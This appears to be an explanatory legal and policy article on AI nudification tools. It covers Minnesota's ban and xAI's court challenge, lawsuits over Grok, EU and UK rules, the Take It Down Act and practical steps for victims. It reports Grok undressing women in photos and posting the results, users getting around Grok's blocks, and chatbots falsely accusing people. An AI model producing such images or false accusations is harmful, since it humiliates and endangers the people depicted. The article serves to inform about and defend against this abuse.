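The text exempts tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning a substantial use of individual technical or artistic skill in controlling the result, and it never mentions AI. Photoshop is therefore lawful when someone uses it to paint a body by hand, but a tool that produces the image when someone types "remove her dress" is not. The status of open-weight image models is less clear. Installing one can take skill, but the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, and a one-sentence prompt may be enough once the model is running.

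The law has no exception for consent. It applies whether or not the company knew about the picture or tried to prevent it, as a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) pointed out.

Minnesota's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. At that maximum, 1,000 nudified images would cost a company $500 million, though a judge could set a much lower figure. The penalties go into an account for victims of crime, according to Davis and Pampuch (2026) in *Nudification technology*, a summary for the state's legislators. Victims can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

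### The argument over free speech

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent. Its case is that the law bans too much else, and so violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Lawyers call this an overbreadth challenge. A court can strike down an entire law, including its constitutional parts, if its unconstitutional applications are substantial in number compared with its legitimate ones. In its brief, the state sets out xAI's objections and answers them.

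| xAI's objection | Minnesota's answer |
|---|---|
| The law covers pictures that contain no nudity | The harm lies in showing a part of the body that the person did not choose to show in that picture |
| It has no exception for politics, art, journalism, medicine or religion | People can make the same pictures with tools that require skill, and parody is not realistic enough to count |
| It bans pictures whose subjects agreed to them | A consenting adult can take a real nude photograph |
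| A company is liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces its rules | xAI can identify misuse on a huge scale and can switch the feature off |
| Laws against sharing such pictures restrict less speech | Those laws work only after the harm, and only if someone finds the picture and the person responsible |

Minnesota's best answer is its last, which compares laws against sharing to putting out buckets when the leak itself needs fixing. Guistolise could have done little to prevent the pictures, since her photograph came from a private account and the man who took it was a friend.

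The state's answer on parody is weaker. xAI gave the example of a satirist depicting a politician as a shirtless strongman. The state replied that parody is exempt and that the satirist could use Photoshop instead, but he would not need Photoshop if parody were clearly exempt. The legal test is whether a reasonable person would believe the chest belongs to the politician, and the chest can look entirely real even in an absurd scene. The suggestion also favours satirists who can draw or edit well, and Photoshop now has its own AI tools.

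A couple who want a nude image of themselves can take a photograph instead of using AI, but a woman deciding whether to have her breast reconstructed after cancer can't photograph a result that doesn't exist yet. An exception for documented consent would be easy to draft, though companies would have to verify the consent.

xAI is on firmest ground when it objects to liability without fault. A company that blocked 199 attempts out of 200, roughly OpenAI's rate in its own tests, would still owe Minnesota a penalty for the other one, just like a company that blocked none. The judge could reduce the penalty for the more careful company, but its lawyers would have to plan for the maximum. xAI said it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, and a cautious competitor might well do the same. A better law would give companies a defence if they had taken reasonable precautions and fixed the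 failure quickly.

#### Whose speech is it?

The state also argues that xAI has no free-speech claim of its own. It says Grok Imagine is a tool, like a decryption program or a lock pick, and only the people using it express anything. The state adds that xAI can't speak for those users, because it forbids them to nudify real people and has sued some of them. xAI replied that it can challenge an overbroad law without proving that it is speaking itself.

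This affects how strictly a court will examine the law. If the law targets speech for its content, judges apply strict scrutiny, and Minnesota has to show that no less restrictive law would work as well. If it regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, they apply intermediate scrutiny, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

The state's claim that it regulates only a tool is hard to accept completely, because the same function can remove a woman's shirt or add a hat, and only what the finished picture shows makes one edit illegal. But judges allow some laws that depend on what a picture shows. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing intimate pictures without consent. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the ban narrow enough to pass, so the decision doesn't support the argument Ellison's lawyers cite it for, that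 such pictures have no constitutional protection. The ban also covered only sharing without consent, so the decision gives less support to a law that applies regardless of consent.

Neither side has an estimate of how many lawful pictures the ban would stop, which could help decide the case. In its complaint, xAI reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests had followed, but it gave no such estimate. Minnesota argues that this omission defeats the challenge, because the challenger has to show that the ban's unconstitutional applications are substantial. xAI offered coloring pages and restored family photographs as good uses of Grok, but they don't help its case because the ban doesn't affect them.

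The US Justice Department argued on 18 August that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. It took no side on the injunction. Minnesota's law does go further than federal law, but that does not by itself make it unconstitutional, since states often regulate more strictly than Congress does.

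### Two rulings, neither on free speech

xAI asked for an emergency order on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused it on 31 July. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement for the rest of the lawsuit.

Frank's main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after Walz signed the law. He wrote that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State".

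AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). His ruling therefore let Minnesota enforce the law for now without deciding whether it was valid.

xAI appealed the same day. It disputed that it had delayed, and said that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against sexualizing real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction for the duration of the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)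 relates.

The appeals judges must have been less troubled than Frank by xAI's delay. They probably also thought the company had a serious argument, because courts normally consider the chance of success before blocking a law. But one sentence can't show which argument persuaded them and doesn't bind the judges who decide the appeal. Minnesota said it would keep defending the law.

It is also unclear how much of the law the order pauses. Press reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked the lower court to protect only xAI. In addition, the defendant is the attorney general, who does not control private lawsuits. A woman whose picture a nudification site altered in August might still be able to sue the site under the Minnesota law, although the site's lawyers would surely cite the appeals court's order.

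### Who made the picture?

On 2 January, a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026). She sued two xAI companies in a California federal court on 23 January, for herself "and all others similarly situated" (*Class Action Complaint*, 2026). She alleges that xAI knew its product endangered women and girls, failed to add safeguards, and chose to profit from the demand for humiliating images (complaint quoted in *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

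Other women joined her. In May xAI asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to make them use their real names, arguing that they had not shown why they needed pseudonyms (Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al*). On 30 July a judge let them stay anonymous because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). The ruling is important because a woman who sues over a fake sexual image under her own name connects her name to the image in public records, and some of the people who harassed her are likely to be watching.

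On 28 September xAI failed to get the deepfake suit against it paused or moved to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling concerns whether xAI is liable.

A second proposed class action concerns pictures of children. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, say that people used Grok to turn family photographs into sexual abuse material, and they accuse xAI of obstructing a police investigation. They have also sued Stability AI, which releases open-weight image models. They allege that it trained its models on abuse images and released them without adequate safeguards, so that other companies could build nudification apps on them. If that claim succeeded, a developer could be liable for software it no longer controls. But the link between Stability AI and the harm is harder to prove, because the app's maker and its user both made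 their own choices after the model was released.

A third suit, filed in August, alleges that xAI trained Grok on abusive pictures Grok had made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Minnesota's brief also mentions cases brought by two Arkansas families and a British member of parliament, and notes that SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

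#### xAI's own suit

In July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user over sexualized deepfakes. It accuses users like the defendant of evading Grok's technical blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent.

That suit rests on the theory that the user made the picture and xAI is another victim, or at least an innocent toolmaker. The women in California say xAI built a product that undressed people in pictures on request, then published the results from its own account. Minnesota calls the pictures the users' creations when it denies that xAI has any free-speech rights, but holds xAI responsible for supplying the tool.

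These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The user chose the woman and asked for her clothes to be removed, while the software generated the body and, on X, posted the picture. A court could hold both the user and the company behind the software liable, as it might hold both a newspaper and the person who paid for a defamatory advertisement in it. xAI's account fits a user who worked hard to get around the filters better than it fits the plain requests that Grok granted around New Year. xAI's position that users create the pictures also supports its claim to immunity under Section 230.

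Suing individual users may deter others. xAI also has records that victims lack, including account details and prompts, and a victim may need them before she can sue the man who digitally undressed her. But xAI could have difficulty relying on its terms of service. In August, another California judge found in a privacy case that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given a user clear enough notice of the terms to bind him, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. A user sued over a deepfake could try the same defence.

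### What Britain and the EU require of suppliers

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create intimate or sexually explicit pictures of identifiable people without their consent. Under the deal that EU negotiators reached in May, the ban covers companies that market a system for this purpose, or that market a general system without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use. It also covers people who use a system to make such pictures. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

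Requiring reasonable measures avoids the main weakness of Minnesota's law. It gives a defense to a developer whose filter rarely fails, but not to a site that promises to undress anyone. The drawback is that regulators and courts have to decide what is reasonable. A fair minimum would be any safeguard that several competitors already use, such as the refusals that Reuters reporters got from Grok's rivals in January.

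Britain dealt with the tools separately from the images. In January 2026 ministers said they would use the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to make it a crime to supply tools designed to create fake intimate images. A law limited to such tools would suit dedicated nudification sites better than Grok, which people also use to write emails and restore old photographs.

### The inquiries into Grok

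Within about a month of the surge, four regulators had opened inquiries under existing laws.

| Regulator | Opened in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | 12 January | Whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content |
| California's attorney general, Rob Bonta | 14 January | xAI's part in making and spreading nonconsensual sexual images |
| European Commission | 26 January | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, as the Digital Services Act requires |
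| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February | Whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully |

Bonta moved fastest. Two days after opening the investigation, he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. Such a letter is a threat to sue and has no legal force by itself.

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act applies to X because users share content there, but Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app because of the way the Act treats chatbots. This gap is serious because X's restrictions worked worst outside the public @Grok account. The Information Commissioner can partly fill it, since a photograph of a recognizable person is personal data wherever someone edits it.

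The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but its investigation still seemed unresolved in early December, more than ten months after it opened. Canada's Privacy Commissioner reached a conclusion in five months but cannot impose fines under the law it applied.

The table below sets out who can be liable for sexualized images of adults. The rules for images of children are stricter almost everywhere.

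| Place | Person who makes or shares the picture | Company whose model makes it | Seller of a nudification tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Criminal liability for creating, requesting or sharing it without consent | Possible fines under online safety law, with a gap for some chatbots, and under data protection law | The government promised a new offence in January 2026 |
| European Union | Criminal liability for publishing explicit fakes likely to cause serious harm; countries have until June 2027 to comply | Fines if it lacked reasonable safety measures, from 2 December 2026 | Fines for marketing a system for this purpose, from the same date |
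| United States, federal law | Criminal liability for publishing it or threatening to; the DEFIANCE Act would add civil suits | No specific ban on supplying the model | No specific ban on selling the tool |
| Minnesota | Not covered by the 2026 law | Up to $500,000 per use, plus damages to victims; enforcement paused since 2 October 2026 | The same, plus a ban on advertising |
| California | xAI is suing a user, though not necessarily under California law | Class actions against xAI pending, with no reported ruling on liability | Stability AI is accused of supplying models for such tools; no reported ruling on liability |

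## What can a targeted person do, and how well does it work?

Lawsuits take months or years, but a woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online usually wants it gone that day. In the United States, she can now demand that a social network remove it within 48 hours. A chatbot's false claim about her is harder to remove, because the chatbot may repeat it in its next answer.

### Saving the evidence

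A person targeted with an altered picture should save the evidence before asking for removal, because the platform may delete the only proof of who posted it. They need the link, the account name, the date and time, and a screenshot of the whole page, including comments and any visible prompt. The original photograph also helps, since it shows what the software changed. If the picture shows a child, saving a copy can be a crime, so it is safer to note the link and account and call the police.

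A targeted person should also separate what she knows from what she suspects, because presenting a guess as fact could harm an innocent man and damage her own credibility. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a pilot of a chatbot that interviews victims and drafts a report for them. Its sample report names the contact who shared the pictures on WhatsApp and states separately that an ex-partner may have been the source.

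A person accused by a chatbot needs different records, because its answer can change each time. If she sends the company one screenshot, an employee may try the same question, get a harmless reply and close the complaint. She should save the exact question, the full answer with its sources, the product and model names, the date, and a link to the conversation if the product offers one. She can then ask the same neutral question in 20 new chats and count how many answers repeat the accusation. "It called me a thief in 6 of 20 answers" is much harder to dismiss than one screenshot, and the neutral wording shows that she didn't provoke the accusation. If her employer also saw the claim, the employer's copy is valuable, because an American defamation suit requires that someone other than her received the claim.

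### Reporting it

A targeted person should report threats and stalking to the police first. Reporting to the AI company is also worthwhile if its product evidently made the material, because the company can suspend the user and delete anything it hosts. It can't remove a picture from someone else's website. The report should include anything that identifies the user. Jane Doe, for example, gave OpenAI her alleged stalker's name and email address.

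Reporting the picture to the platform that hosts it usually matters more. Indicator looked for ways to report sexual deepfakes on 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found one on all but Apple's App Store. Some were hard to find or use. Bluesky listed deepfakes under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account to report them. A Cornell Tech student found that ads for paid services could push the official forms down in search results.

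In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. Most of these platforms left a reported picture visible while they reviewed the report. *Mapping the Burden* also criticizes designs that hide the picture only from the person who reported it. A victim should therefore check from a different account, or ask a friend to look, before concluding that the picture is gone.

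### The Take It Down Act

The Act's criminal provisions took effect in May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for its removal rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The removal rules apply to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' own posts, messages, pictures or videos, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate pictures. The person shown doesn't need an account there and can authorize someone else to request removal.

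The U.S. Congress requires a request to contain four things in writing:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information to find the picture, such as a link
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant facts
- contact details

The statement can be as short as "This is a fake made from my holiday photograph, and I never agreed to its publication." The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request, so leaving out the signature could delay the removal by days.

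A humiliating picture qualifies only if it is intimate under a definition Congress borrowed from a 2022 law, which broadly requires bare genitals, bare breasts or sexual conduct. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted would not meet that definition, although a platform's own rules may still prohibit them. Harlan and her co-authors add that it is unclear what duties AI companies have if they build image generators but don't host users' posts.

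The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies" within the same 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rules, tells platforms in its guide for businesses that victims do not have to report duplicates. But a cropped copy is arguably not identical, and Congress did not define "reasonable efforts", so a victim is safer listing every link she can find.

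#### Enforcement

The FTC (2026) announced when enforcement began on 19 May that a platform that breaks the removal rules can face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, ignoring 1,000 could cost a platform about $53 million. On 20 May, the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In its template for such letters, the FTC (2026) told recipients that they seemed to lack a removal process and gave them 48 hours to contact the agency.

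The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises victims to complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov if 48 hours pass without removal. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have announced a penalty against any platform under the Act or published the number of complaints it has received. Victims depend on the FTC to enforce the deadline because the Act does not let them sue a platform for missing it.

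The criminal provisions apply to the person who posts the picture. Knowingly publishing a realistic fake of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and threatening to do so carries up to 18 months. A court must also order the offender to compensate the victim.

*First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler of Ohio was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so most of the sentence probably reflects those crimes. One woman told police that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Police charged Strahler with misdemeanors, but after his release he kept harassing his victims, according to court records. The FBI took over after more women came forward.

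#### The fear of false requests

Critics worry that people will use the Act to remove lawful material. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" but accepts that nonconsensual images do serious harm. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims, objects that the Act contains no safeguards against false complaints.

The main problem is that platforms have an incentive to remove too much. A platform that leaves up an unlawful picture risks a $53,088 penalty, but the Act protects it from lawsuits if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries particularly about trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech that the administration dislikes. President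 Trump has told Congress that he would use the law himself.

Supporters can reply that speed is the purpose of the law, because a platform can restore a lawful picture later but can't make a woman's colleagues forget a fake nude. A valid request must also concern an intimate picture and carry a signature, so the Act gives a politician no right to have an unflattering article removed. But these limits help only if the platform checks requests, and a busy platform has little reason to check carefully.

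Congress could fix much of this without slowing removals. Copyright law already lets a user contest a removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Similar rules would protect a sex worker whose pictures of herself are reported by a rival, as long as she could contest the removal without giving her home address to a stranger. No one knows how often false requests succeed, and the Act does not require platforms to publish figures on these removals.

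### Matching copies of a picture

A removal request deals with a picture on one platform. To block copies elsewhere, an adult can use StopNCII, a tool that the British charity SWGfL developed with Meta. She selects the picture on her phone or computer, and the software calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash. The picture stays on her device, and StopNCII sends the hash to participating companies, which compare it with uploads.

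When a platform finds a match, it reviews the picture under its own policies and may decide not to remove it, according to StopNCII's *FAQ*. StopNCII accepts pictures of people in underwear, so it covers some images that the Act does not. To use it, a person must be shown in the picture and have a copy of it. People who were under 18 in the picture can use a separate American service, also called Take It Down.

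One of StopNCII's methods for photographs, PDQ, reduces a picture to a hash of 256 ones and zeros that records its broad pattern of light and dark. Saving the picture at lower quality changes only a few of these digits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half, so the software can still recognize the copy. For videos, StopNCII uses a different kind of hash that matches only exact copies of the file.

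This system detects copies of a known picture, so it misses newly generated ones. If a man asks an image generator for another nude of the same woman, the new picture may have a different pose, body and background. Her friends would recognize her face, but the pattern of light and dark is new, so the hash doesn't match. She would have to find each new picture and create a hash for it, while he could make dozens in an afternoon. She also can't submit ordinary photographs of herself in advance, because StopNCII accepts only intimate ones.

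StopNCII also does not work on encrypted messaging services or on sites that haven't joined. Google's decision to join, reported in Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*, was useful because a picture that no longer appears in search results is harder to find, even if the hosting site refuses to cooperate. The tool works best against a former partner who keeps reposting the same few pictures.

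### How quickly platforms remove pictures

The best experiment on removals predates the Act. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated nude pictures of five invented women, checked that the women did not resemble real people, and posted 50 copies on X from ten new accounts. They reported half as copyright infringement and half as nonconsensual nudity, then tracked the posts for 21 days.

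| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures reported | 25 | 25 |
| Pictures removed | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed in 21 days |
| Accounts that posted them | All five temporarily suspended | No action |
| Identification required | Full name, email and street address | Full name, email and official ID |

For each woman, X removed all the copyright-reported pictures within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may represent only about five separate decisions. But even with five decisions on each side, chance would produce a split this complete less than 1% of the time. The pictures in the experiment averaged only eight views each, so it doesn't show how X treats pictures that are spreading quickly. In a preliminary test, reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another, even when the same account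 had posted both.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman may have no claim to a picture of herself that someone else took. When someone reported a picture on copyright grounds, X also passed their name and street address to the person who had posted it, which could be dangerous for someone hiding from a stalker.

The lead author, Qiwei Li, concluded that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (quoted in Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). If Li is right, the Take It Down Act should make nudity reports more effective, but nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment since the removal rules took effect. Indicator and Harlan's team examined reporting forms and policies but did not test whether platforms removed the pictures.

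A new test should cover several platforms, measure removals against the 48-hour deadline and check whether duplicates are removed too. It should also include false requests against lawful pictures that the researchers posted themselves, to show how often platforms wrongly remove them, as critics fear.

### Correcting a false statement

The Act does not cover false statements in words. If a person sent the accusation, the victim should reply to whoever received it. The AI company can't retract a letter that someone has already sent to the victim's employer, even if its chatbot wrote it.

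If the chatbot itself made the false accusation, she can ask the company to correct it. A good request quotes the question and answer, includes proof that the answer is false, and asks for a specific result, such as "Stop stating that I have a criminal conviction." The fix depends on the source of the error. If the chatbot misreads a web page, the company can stop using that page or suppress the summary. If the page itself is wrong, she should also ask its publisher to correct it. If the claim comes from the model itself, filters and further training can make it rarer but can't guarantee that it won't return.

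None of these measures affects another company's model or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In Europe, a targeted person also has a legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

A formal notice is a letter to the company's legal department that identifies the false statements, demands that the company stop making them, and asks it to preserve its records. It doesn't have to come from a lawyer. The letter doesn't by itself change the model, but false statements made after the company receives it are usually the most useful ones to sue over, because the company can hardly claim it didn't know. The targeted person should therefore keep testing the chatbot and saving the results.

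She should keep proof of delivery and also use any complaint form the company provides. When the Munich publishers emailed Google, it told them to fill one in. The notice should dispute only what is false. If she also denies a true but embarrassing statement, the company has a reason to doubt the rest. She shouldn't wait indefinitely for an answer, because many US states allow only a year to sue for libel.

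### What it costs the victim

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 American adults between April and August 2025 about reporting intimate images of themselves. To report a picture, people had to look at it again and fit what had happened into narrow categories. Platforms often rejected complaints as illegitimate, stopped responding, or even punished the person who complained. Many victims eventually left platforms they had relied on for friendship and support.

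The thirteen interviews took place before platforms had to comply with the new removal rules, and they are too few to show how common these experiences are. But other research has had similar results. In a survey that Li and Kennon's team cite, fewer than 30% of adults who had reported such abuse to the police found reporting it helpful. Harlan and her co-authors cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which 95% of the people interviewed were dissatisfied with platforms' responses.

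Even when a platform meets every deadline, the victim still does most of the work. She has to search for pictures of herself, document them, report them, check that they have been removed, and start again when they appear on another site. A friend or a support organization can do some of this for her, since the Act allows an authorized person to make requests on her behalf. Suing is often unaffordable, and it can draw more attention to the pictures unless a judge lets her use a pseudonym.

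Some companies sell help to victims of sextortion, which means threatening to publish someone's intimate pictures unless they pay or comply with other demands. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the activities of one such company, Digital Forensics Corporation, at the FTC's request, according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026). The FTC alleges that the company charged thousands of dollars, falsely promised to identify the blackmailers and end the attacks, and failed to provide the services it sold. Victims can use StopNCII and send Take It Down requests for free, so they have reason to be wary of anyone who charges that much and guarantees that the abuse will stop.
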